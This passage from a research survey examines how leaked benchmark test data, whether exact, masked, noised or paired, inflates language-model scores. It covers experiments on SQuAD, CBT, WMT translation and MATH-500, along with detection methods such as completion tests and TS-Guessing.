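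The two faults also made each other worse. A model will nearly always fail if it has to guess the name `get_annotation`, but it can pass if it remembers the patch. If all the faulty tasks were impossible without such memory, a model that had memorised no patches could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Further gains would then reflect exposure more than programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for these reasons and urged other developers to do the same. It published examples of memorised tasks but no count of them or estimate of the score inflation, so nobody can correct the old scores from this evidence.

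OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks in it, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

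In response to this history, Ganhotra (2026) demands in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score seems more useful than the leakage checks because it would give buyers a number to compare even when auditors can't agree on which items leaked.

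## An experiment comparing masked, noisy and augmented copies

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that models had memorised some of its answers, but it could not measure how much this raised their scores. To measure that, researchers have to control the leak themselves. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley did this in 2024 for *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They leaked the same test sets into training data in exact, masked, noised and augmented form and compared the resulting scores. Their model, GPT-2 Large, dates from 2019 and has only 774 million parameters, so the results are better evidence on how the alterations compare with each other than on how much contamination raises scores today.

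### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, they continued its pretraining, so that a model that had already learned from general text went on predicting the next token in new text. The new text was a benchmark's test split, either exact or altered, mixed with 10,000 samples from WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2. They then finetuned the model on the benchmark's official training split and tested it on the original test items. This sequence resembles what happens when a developer accidentally picks up a leaked test set and later trains the model for the task in the normal way.

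The order of the training data can affect the result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three different shuffles.

Each alteration also had its own in-domain control. For example, the control for noised copies was also trained on noised items, so its training data had the same layout and kind of noise as the contaminated model's. A single control trained on intact items would have been less informative, because its score would also have reflected the difference between intact and altered training data.

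Three of the five benchmarks were summarisation datasets. The other two ask questions:

- SQuAD gives the model a passage from Wikipedia and a question whose answer is a stretch of text in that passage.
- The Children's Book Test (CBT) gives it twenty consecutive sentences from a children's book, then a twenty-first with a word missing. The model has to supply the word, and each item comes with ten candidates.

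Palavalli and colleagues scored both by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the official one. If a passage states that a bridge opened in 1889 and the official answer is "1889", a model that replies "It opened in 1889" scores zero. So a model can also learn from practice items how long its answers should be.

### Scores on SQuAD and CBT

The table shows selected exact-match scores. The baseline model had no test items or extra practice items in its continued pretraining.

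| Benchmark | Added in continued pretraining | Exact match (%) | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Nothing (baseline) | 41.76 | – |
| SQuAD | Noised copies of test items | 52.72 | +10.96 |
| SQuAD | Control: noised items from outside the test | 50.63 | +8.87 |
| SQuAD | Masked copies of test items | 38.77 | −2.99 |
| CBT | Nothing (baseline) | 19.41 | – |
| CBT | Exact copies of test items | 52.06 | +32.65 |
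| CBT | Control: intact items from outside the test | 44.19 | +24.78 |
| CBT | Masked copies of test items | 46.51 | +27.10 |

For noised copies of SQuAD, the subtraction is:

Inflation = 52.72 − 41.76 = 10.96 points

Leak-specific part = 52.72 − 50.63 = 2.09 points

So about 2 of the 11 points came from having trained on the test items, and the control gained the other 9 from items that were not in the test. For exact copies of CBT:

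Inflation = 52.06 − 19.41 = 32.65 points

Leak-specific part = 52.06 − 44.19 = 7.87 points

On CBT, about 8 of the 33 points are specific to the leak. In both cases, practice accounts for at least three quarters of the inflation. Someone who compared only the contaminated model with the clean one would have attributed all 33 points to memorised answers, about four times too many.

The practice effect is oddly large, though, given that the second stage also finetuned the baseline model on the training split. If that stage had taught the baseline all it could learn about the form of the task, a few more practice items beforehand should have added little, but they added nearly 25 points on CBT. The most likely reason is that finetuning left the baseline short of what GPT-2 Large could do. Longer finetuning might then have raised the baseline and reduced the inflation, even with the same leak.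 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw something similar when they gave old and new models the same practice and the gap between them almost vanished. The leak-specific part of the inflation is less affected by this problem because the contaminated model and its control had the same amount of practice.

Training on masked copies of SQuAD lowered the score to about 3 points below the baseline. A leak can therefore reduce a score, at least in a small model that trains on fragments of benchmark items shortly before it learns the task. A low score is thus not evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

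On CBT, masked copies had the opposite effect, raising the score by 27 points to more than double the baseline. That gain was about five sixths of the gain from exact copies. Palavalli and colleagues' general conclusion is that models trained on masked copies score around the baseline or worse, which is true of SQuAD but not of CBT. A developer who relied on this conclusion might decide that partial copies are safe to leave in the training data.

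In the summarisation tests, the model trained on noised copies scored slightly below the baseline on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, although Palavalli and colleagues write that noised copies beat the baseline on every dataset. Its ROUGE-1 score was 26.16, compared with 26.28 for the baseline. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with the official one. The difference is far too small to show that the noised copies did harm.

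A leak can still raise summarization scores. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) from scratch. Its ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail news articles was 24.8 without a leak, 26.8 when the articles had leaked, and 28.8 when the evaluation prompt and official summaries had leaked with them. The experiment had no in-domain control, so some of that gain may also come from training on similar text.

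### Format match

Format match is the best explanation for why noised copies of SQuAD helped so much and masked ones not at all. A leaked item helps most when it has the same layout as the test prompt and ends in the kind of answer the test requires. A noised SQuAD item can still have a passage, a question and a short answer, in that order, so the model trains on the right task even if some of the content is wrong. This also explains why the controls did so well, since they had the format without the test items.

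Format match could also explain the two masking results, depending on what the masking left behind. A SQuAD passage without its question or answer is just Wikipedia text, and predicting its next word gives the model no practice at answering questions. A CBT item is already running text, so even with some of it missing, the model may still learn the task of completing a sentence from a story.

The GPT-2 experiment can't settle this, because masking changes the format and removes information at the same time. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test that kept the information and changed only the format. They used WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. They put some items into the training data as sentences with the right word filled in, and others as multiple-choice questions with the blank, both options and the correct answer.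 Then they tested the models, which had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in both formats.

Models did worse on leaked items presented in the other format than on items they had never seen. For items that leaked as multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the fill-in version fell as the number of copies rose, even though the model had trained on the right answer up to 256 times. This is a more striking case of a harmful leak than masked SQuAD, because nothing was missing from these copies.

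Factual knowledge also carries over between question formats only part of the time. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through a model's training to see whether a fact that the model could retrieve in one type of question was also available in others by the expected point in training. It was in 72.3% of cases for multiple-choice questions, 49.7% for open questions and only 31.9% for sentence completion. The failure on WinoGrande is an extreme case, perhaps because a model can reuse less from learning the answer to one puzzle than from learning a fact about the world.

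Some evidence counts against a strict version of the argument. Wei and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies, with every copy of a biography worded differently, and those models could supply personal details in response to new prompts. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on varied wordings than on identical copies, at least for biographies with many copies. If a leak reaches a model in many forms, what the model learns may therefore be less tied to any one of them.

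The same treatment failed on MMLU, where models trained on reworded questions scored no better than guessing on the originals. But the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of clean text reached only 28%, and guessing gives 25%. That model could hardly answer multiple-choice questions, so the failure is weak evidence about models that can answer them.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) provides some evidence that a more capable model gains an advantage on whichever wording it trained on. Xiao and Cheng analysed versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had finetuned on known leaks from four benchmarks. For each version, they calculated its accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on paraphrases, then subtracted the same gap for the clean model. The difference was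 18.7 points for models trained on the original test items and −9.1 points for models trained on paraphrases. Two controls trained only on the official training split averaged −1.2 points.

These figures don't measure inflation, because a gain that a model makes on both versions cancels out. The −9.1 shows only that the score on the paraphrases rose more than the score on the original test, which may also have risen.

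Format match does not explain the results on every task either. On SQuAD, the small GPT-2 models of Jiang and colleagues scored 9.07 without a leak on F1, a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. Leaking the passages raised the score to 9.78, and leaking passages, prompts and answers raised it to 11.45, as expected if format match matters. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, leaking the reviews alone helped more. Accuracy was 48.3% without a leak, 54.9% with the reviews alone and 51.0% with prompts and answers added. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the task depends mostly on understanding the review, and that the added prompts acted as noise. With two labels, all three scores are near guessing, so they are weak evidence.

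### Noise, timing and the lack of a replication

Standard deviations between the three shuffles were around one point. If both averages in a comparison have that spread, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(1²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 0.82 points

The leak-specific 7.87 points on CBT are nearly ten standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 2.09 points on SQuAD are about 2.6 standard errors, and with three runs on each side, a difference has to reach about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. So it is quite possible that the model gained nothing from noised copies of SQuAD beyond practice. The drop from masked copies is significant at 3.7 standard errors, but Palavalli and colleagues tried many combinations of alteration and dataset, and a few of those should look significant by chance.

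The leak was also much more concentrated than a real one would be. SQuAD's public evaluation set has about 10,600 questions. If the training data included all of them alongside 10,000 samples of WebText, test items made up around half of the documents. By comparison, all the text that researchers inserted into the Hubble models' training data made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller set and 0.016% in the larger.

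GPT-2 Large trained on the leaked items right before finetuning, so it had little chance to forget them. Wei and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model retained nothing measurable from items inserted only in the first quarter of training, and more from items inserted only in the last quarter than from items spread throughout. However, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) reports that earlier machine translation experiments, described in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), showed that a late leak doesn't necessarily inflate scores more than an evenly spread one.

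As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a larger or newer model. The closest is Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, which has the same two stages but uses only exact copies. They continued pretraining four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For the contaminated versions, they placed five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP among the first 2 billion tokens. The other 23 billion tokens were clean, so these models had far more opportunity to forget the test items than GPT-2 Large did.

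At first the models seemed to forget the leaked items. Scores jumped when the models were trained on them, then fell until the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. The gap returned after finetuning on the official training splits, which contained no test items, and after reinforcement learning on the same splits. It was above 2 points in every reported case except the smallest model's GSM8K score after finetuning. That model's gap reached 4 points after reinforcement learning.

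To check whether the contaminated models had simply become better at mathematics and programming, the researchers tested them on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval. After finetuning, the contaminated models had almost no additional advantage on these tests, so the gain was specific to the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they had some additional advantage on these tests. The error bars on all these gaps account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps of 2 to 4 points.

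This suggests that the leak's late timing in the GPT-2 experiment was not the only reason it had an effect. Finetuning can bring back an advantage that had seemed to disappear billions of tokens earlier. A developer who checks a model for inflated scores only before post-training may therefore miss inflation that appears afterwards.

Finetuning can also reduce the advantage a model gets from leaked test data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with up to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They then finetuned the models on the MATH training split and measured how well they predicted the official test solutions. Finetuning improved the predictions when there had been fewer than ten copies, made no difference at ten, and made them worse above ten, because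 the models lost more by forgetting memorised solutions than they gained from the extra training.

If GPT-2 Large behaved in the same way, its scores depend on the number of copies as well as on the alteration, and the ranking of alterations could change with that number. Jiang and colleagues found a similar reversal without any finetuning. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, repeating the leaked items raised scores at first, but they began to fall at around ten repetitions, and by twenty some were below those of the clean model. Nobody has yet compared masked, noised and augmented copies while varying the number of copies.

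## Training on part of a test item

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, training on masked copies of test items lowered GPT-2 Large's score on SQuAD but raised it on CBT. What a model can gain from such training depends on which part of the item is left unmasked.

A test item can have up to four parts: a context such as a passage, a question, the wrong options and the correct answer. For example, a reading test item might have a passage about a town, the question "When did the bridge open?" and the answer "1889". A masked copy lacks at least one of these parts, or a piece of one, and keeps the rest unchanged.

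If the passage and question leak without the answer, the model becomes familiar with the text but isn't trained to find the answer in it. This is transductive learning, which the definition of contamination excludes.

If the answer leaks without the question, the effect depends largely on the answer's length. A short answer to a question about a bridge, such as "1889", appears in many unrelated texts, so seeing it in training doesn't help the model answer the question. A long answer, such as the official translation of a sentence, is distinctive enough to memorise, but the model will reproduce it only if something in the test prompt triggers it.

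A copy that keeps the question and answer but omits the passage ("When did the bridge open? 1889") is probably the most harmful of these copies. The model can learn to answer without the passage, so its score on a reading test no longer measures reading.

When Jiang and colleagues ran their GPT-2 experiments in 2024, developers checking for contamination mostly looked for the input text of test items. The SQuAD results suggested that leaking the answers mattered more than leaking the inputs. So did a second measure on CNN/Daily Mail, an automatic rating of the summaries' coherence, which was 0.54 without a leak, 0.51 when only the articles leaked and 0.64 when the official summaries leaked too. Training a larger GPT-2 on 60 copies of the complete items raised ROUGE-1 only from 27.5 to 28.4, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the articles alone at that size.

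### Leaking one or both sides of a translation

Translation allows a cleaner comparison because both parts of an item are usually full sentences. The source is the text the model has to translate, and the target is the official translation.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues trained two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens. They first searched the training data for their test items and dropped the roughly 10% of test items that already appeared in it. For each experiment, they took a saved version of the partly trained clean model, replaced some of the remaining training examples with test items, and otherwise continued training as before.

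The test items came from WMT 2023, an annual translation contest. The researchers leaked the source text alone, its translation alone, or both together in the layout of the test prompt, with 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item. They inserted the copies 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread them evenly between the 30% and 90% points.

The table shows the effect of a late leak on BLEU, averaged over 13 language pairs. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with the official one. The clean models averaged 15.2 and 22.5.

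| Leaked part | Copies | Change for 1B model | Change for 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Source only | 10 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Source only | 100 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Target only | 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Target only | 10 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Target only | 100 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Both together | 1 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Both together | 10 | +3.4 | +8.0 |
| Both together | 100 | +5.2 | +14.6 |

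Training on 100 copies of the official translations helped the 8B model less than training on one copy of the complete items, which pair the source text with its translation. Each condition was run only once, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but chance can't explain the effect of the complete items. Training on 100 copies of them nearly doubled the 8B model's English-to-Czech score, from 22.7 to 44.9.

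Some of the gain came from practice at translating. To estimate how much, the researchers also tested the models on WMT 2024, which had not leaked. On the five language pairs with scores for both years, 100 late copies raised the 8B model's average by 13.8 BLEU points on the leaked test and 2.9 on WMT 2024. About 11 points are therefore specific to the leak, although a BLEU point may not represent the same improvement on both tests.

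The paired leak probably matters most because it links the source, which the model sees in the test prompt, to the target it must produce. Training on the source alone gives the model no answer to recall. If it trains on the target alone, it has seen the answer but not which source it belongs to, so it must rely on its own translation ability to find the right sentence among more than 9,000.

A further experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues supports this explanation. They leaked both sides of each test item as separate, unlabelled texts, with one copy late in training. This inflated scores more than leaking the target alone, especially when the two texts were in the same training batch, but less than leaking them as a labelled pair. The models may have partly linked the two texts themselves. However, the labelled pair also matched the format of the test prompt, so its advantage doesn't come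 only from pairing.

The larger model, with 8B parameters, gained nearly twice as much as the smaller one from a single paired copy and nearly three times as much from 100. Larger models generally memorise more from each exposure, and a better translator may find it easier to connect a source with its target. Leaking both sides separately inflated scores more than leaking the target alone, and this difference was also larger in the 8B model. But even 100 paired copies did not raise scores for Yoruba, a language the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. The 8B model scored 1.4 for Yoruba to English without the leak and 1.3 with it.

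The timing of the leak also affected scores. With 100 paired copies, an early leak raised the 8B model's German-to-English score to about 70, but the score fell to about 40 by the end of training. A late leak left the final score at 47.6, compared with 33.6 for the clean model. Spreading the leak evenly through training inflated final scores the most. Across all conditions, the largest rise for any language pair was about 30 points in the 8B model and 9 in the 1B model. Leaking only one side of the pair had no consistent effect at any point in training.

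Programming may follow a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which paired leaks strongly affected code models tested straight after pretraining but had little effect on models that were finetuned first. But Kocyigit and Yildirim found that finetuning restored an advantage that had faded, so finetuning does not reliably remove the effect of a leak.

### The same translation under a different source

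*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, May 2026) seems to contradict the finding that leaked targets are nearly harmless on their own. It examines a system that translates Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. An earlier team had reported a BLEU score of 61.5, but the released model scored only 37.0.

Toutou and colleagues found that 16 of the 50 official translations in the test set also appeared in the training data, apart from differences in formatting. Most were short medical instructions. "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"), for example, occurred 87 times in training. The model that did best on these 16 items scored 83.8 on them but only 37.3 on the other 34. The gap was at least 29 points for all five models they tested.

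The German translation of one test item, "Werde fein zerrieben" ("be finely ground"), was in the training data, but the item's hieroglyphic source had no overlap with any source there. Toutou and colleagues take this as direct evidence that a model can memorise a target independently of the source. For 10 of the 16 items, at least one training example had the same German translation but hieroglyphs that were less than 5% similar.

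Each of these German phrases, however, was the correct output for some other hieroglyphic inscription, so the model had been trained to produce it in the test's format. Kocyigit and colleagues' target-only leak contained no source or prompt. The hieroglyphic training set also had only 18,669 pairs, and the same instructions recurred often. A weak cue may be enough to select a phrase that a model has produced dozens of times, whereas the WMT models had to pick one sentence out of thousands.

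The sources of the 16 contaminated items also overlapped more with the training data, at 0.88 on average compared with 0.54 for the clean items. But a program that relied on source similarity alone, copying the translation of the most similar training source, scored only 22.0 on the 16 items. Another program, which could see the official translation and copied the closest German sentence from training, scored 81.8. Memorised phrases could therefore account for nearly all of the models' scores on these items, provided that something in the source allowed the models to identify the right phrase.

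*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a documented leak. It studied Bloomz, a model whose developers had finetuned it on FLORES, a set of sentences available in some 200 languages. On two other datasets, Bloomz's translations from English into Tamil scored close to zero, so it could hardly translate into Tamil. On FLORES, it scored far higher, even when the source sentences had been changed. For instance, Tan and colleagues had another model translate the Portuguese sentences into Vietnamese, then gave Bloomz the Vietnamese versions to translate. These shared few phrases with the official Vietnamese text (30.8 BLEU), but Bloomz's Tamil output scored 79.4.

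The two results are therefore compatible. A leaked target has little effect as plain text but can raise scores when it appears as the answer to a translation prompt, even if its source was different. A developer who checks only for leaked sources would miss the second kind of leak. This happened with the hieroglyphs, where the earlier team had removed duplicates by source only.

The scores of 83.8 and 37.3 come from different items, so the gap between them does not measure inflation. Short stock phrases are easier to translate than the clean items, even without a leak. Measuring inflation would require a model trained without any of the 16 phrases. Toutou and colleagues removed every document that had supplied a test item, 28.4% of the training data. One model's score on the 16 items fell only from 77.9 to 73.3, because half of the phrases also occurred in other documents. The leak also cannot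 fully explain the original score of 61.5. According to the researchers' simulation, that score would require a much higher share of contaminated items than the 32% they found.

### Completing a question from its first part

An auditor can also mask the test instead of the training data. In a completion test, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a question to continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, it may have memorised the question.

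*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this test to investigate why Alibaba's Qwen models improved at mathematics even after training with random rewards. One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the first 40% of the problem, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question and then the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B instead made up a question about divisors.

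The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly.

| Model | Benchmark | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

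The comparison with Llama can't prove a leak by itself, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is much better at mathematics and might therefore be better at predicting how problems end. LiveMathBench is newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the model can't have memorised its problems and could complete them only by prediction. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed none, which makes skill an unlikely explanation for its 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500.

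The newer problems also have to be as predictable as the old ones, and many completion tests are weak on this point. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran the test on seven open models and found that success depended heavily on how many words were missing. When a MATH-500 problem was missing at most eight words, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close enough to the original wording to count as a match in 31.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% when 25 or more words were missing. At the 60% cut, more than a third of MATH-500 problems are missing eight words or fewer.

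As a control, Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. No model completed any problem exactly when shown its first 40% or 60%. When shown the first 80%, the models completed 8.6% overall and 6.2% of the 2026 problems, which were newer than every model. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and sometimes the hidden part contained nothing else. Without this control, an auditor who showed models 80% of each problem would have mistaken these guesses for memory.

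Anand also checked each apparent match against other model families and counted it only if those models mostly failed to complete the same problem. At the 60% cut, this reduced the share of suspicious MATH-500 problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the remaining share was between 0.6% and 1.6%. The evidence against Qwen2.5 therefore holds under this stricter test. Wu and colleagues' main result also used exact matches at a cut where Anand found no false alarms.

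Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models could answer the incomplete problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 72.2% from the full text. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4%, but it is a poor comparison because it answered only 1.6% of the complete problems. The instruction-tuned version of Llama is a fairer comparison, with 43.6% correct on the complete problems and 15.0% on the incomplete ones. Some answers must therefore be obtainable by luck or from the visible text, unless Llama had also seen the problems. The control benchmark, LiveMathBench, is also a weak comparison because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of it with the full text, so its score could not fall much when text was removed.

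A low completion rate doesn't show that a model was never trained on the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of them, but only 5.8% after post-training. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6%, and Anand found that the new model completed 2.6%. The new model may still benefit from what its predecessor memorised, but nobody has measured this.

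### Guessing a hidden wrong option

TS-Guessing (Testset Slot Guessing) hides a smaller piece of the item. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models a multiple-choice question with the correct answer marked and one wrong option blanked out, and asked for the missing text. They hid a wrong option because a capable model can often work out the right one. A question can have many possible wrong answers, so reproducing the benchmark's exact wording suggests that the model has seen the item.

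On MMLU, ChatGPT restored the hidden option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%, compared with 0% for Llama 2 13B and 1% for Mistral 7B. When Deng and colleagues finetuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%. This shows that exposure to the test set raises the rate, but not how often a model can restore the option without that exposure.

In the planet question, a model that sees Venus, Mercury and Earth would probably guess Mars without having memorised anything. Deng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by removing items with yes-or-no options, mathematical symbols or two very similar options, but these filters can't catch every predictable set of options. The open models' low scores are also ambiguous. Many of these models gave the correct answer whatever the instructions said, so a failure could mean that the model misunderstood the task.

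In March 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reported much lower rates for later models. On 513 MMLU questions, GPT-4o restored 15.6% of the hidden options word for word, and Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, 21.4%. The paper concludes that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation because it also counts guesses that share at least half their words with the hidden option, and cases where the model restores a word missing from the question. Anybody who reads English well can fill in many such words, and the study did not test newer questions to measure how often this happens.

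The paper's result for DeepSeek-R1 looks like a measurement error. The model supposedly restored no option or missing word exactly, yet came close on 76.6% of the options. It also answered only 29.2% of a separate set of MMLU questions correctly, which is barely better than guessing and implausibly low for that model. Faulty processing of the model's output seems more likely than the paper's explanation, a special form of memorisation.

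*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides the missing control by comparing newly generated questions on machine learning and finance with three existing benchmarks. All three models tested guessed the hidden options much less often on the new questions, as one would expect if the old benchmarks had leaked. But the new questions may also have less predictable wrong options, so a fair control would need new questions that match the old ones in difficulty and style.

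### Which detectors survive masking

Most detectors assume that the model trained on the whole item, so they can miss a masked copy even if every remaining word is unchanged. Suppose the bridge item has a passage of 100 words and a question of 10, and only the question and its short answer leaked. An auditor who searches for the passage and question together is looking for 103 runs of eight words, and only three of them are in the question. The match is about 3%, far below the 70% that Google's PaLM team required to count an item as contaminated.

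Min-K% Prob has a similar problem. With k = 20, it averages the log-probabilities of the 22 least probable of the 110 words. At least 12 of these must come from the passage, which was not in the training data. Probably nearly all of them do, because training made the question's words more probable, so the leaked words hardly affect the score.

Both methods work better if the auditor checks each part separately. Kocyigit and colleagues did this, flagging an item if more than 70% of either its source or its target appeared in one continuous match. Most of the items they flagged matched on one side only. Since one-sided leaks barely changed their models' scores, a count of flagged items would greatly overstate how much contamination inflated those scores. Searching by part is less useful for short answers, since a date or a single name appears in too many unrelated documents.

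Nobody appears to have tested all the detectors on each kind of masked copy, so the table shows the results expected from how the detectors work.

| What leaked | Detectors likely to work | Detectors likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Question without answer | Search or perplexity for the question; completion test | CDD, because the model has no answer to repeat |
| Long answer without question | Search or perplexity for the answer | Completion test; any score for the whole item |
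| Question and answer without passage | Search or perplexity for those parts; completion test on the question | Any score dominated by the passage |
| Question and answer without wrong options | Search or perplexity for those parts; completion test on the question | TS-Guessing |

The order test can still detect contamination after masking if the remaining parts are in the benchmark's order, as in a file with only the questions. The auditor would have to leave out the same parts before shuffling, because text the model never saw would interrupt the memorised sequence.

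The completion test can also flag a harmless leak. A model that trained on the MATH-500 questions without their solutions could recite them perfectly and still have to solve each one. Wu and colleagues' second measure helps rule out this case, because a model that answers correctly before seeing the whole problem has probably memorised more than the question.

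## Wrong, inexact and random answers

Unlike masking, answer noise leaves a leaked question intact and changes only its answer. This can separate memory from reasoning more sharply than changing the question, because a model that works out the answer is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer as the leaked item.

This section distinguishes four situations. A leaked copy may give the correct answer in different words from the official one, or it may give a wrong answer. The official answer key may itself be wrong, so that a model trained on even an exact copy learns a mistake. Finally, a developer may assign rewards at random during reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The table shows what to expect in each situation on the planet question, where the right answer is Mercury.

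| Situation | Model that answers from memory | Model that works out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked copy says "the innermost planet" | Repeats the phrase; the score depends on the checker | Answers "Mercury" and gets the point |
| Leaked copy says "Mars" | Answers "Mars" and loses the point | Answers "Mercury" and gets the point |
| Official key says "Venus" by mistake | Answers "Venus" and gets the point | Answers "Mercury" and loses the point |
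| Random rewards in later training | May recall stored answers more reliably | No change, unless training brings out better habits |

Random rewards don't require any leak during reinforcement learning, but some researchers treat a gain from them as a sign that the model had already memorised the test.

### Inexact answers and strict checkers

Many automatic checkers compare a model's answer with the official one as text or by simple rules, so they may reject "1/2" when the official answer is "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the official ones. A memorised inexact answer could therefore raise a model's score with one checker but not another.

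Strict checkers also favour exact copies of the reference answers, regardless of whether the model solved the problems. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker in the same review rejected 10.4% of correct answers. At that rate, a model that solved every problem but wrote the answers in its own way would score about 90%, compared with 100% for a model that had memorised the answer key.

Practice explains most of what GPT-2 Large gained from SQuAD copies with machine-written answers, so it is unclear whether the answers themselves helped.

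### Wrong answers in leaked copies

A model can probably memorise a wrong answer as easily as a right one, since the models in Singh's experiment learned some arbitrary links between codes and options. A leaked file with many wrong answers should therefore lower the score of a model that relies on it.

Some related evidence comes from reinforcement learning, although there the wrong answers are in the training questions, not the test. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct answers with the model's own mistakes. Average scores across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Random mistakes can do less damage. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the errors,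 but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Most detectors should still find a copied test question that has a wrong answer. The question is unchanged, so text search, question perplexity and the completion test work as before. CDD does not check whether an output is correct, so it could also flag a memorised wrong answer such as "Mars". An auditor who looks only for suspiciously high scores would miss this leak.

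### What happens when rewards are random

The experiments with random rewards mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

Advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers the planet question with "Mercury" three times and "Mars" once. With correct rewards, each "Mercury" has an advantage of +0.58 and "Mars" has −1.73. If coin flips determine the rewards instead, and "Mars" and one "Mercury" are rewarded, those two answers each have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1. Over many questions, these random changes should cancel out, and the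 model should learn nothing about which answers are right.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its gain on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
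| The required format | 13.8 |

Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from the rewards that worked for Qwen. Shao and colleagues' result for format rewards suggests that Qwen's starting score was low partly because its answers were badly formatted.

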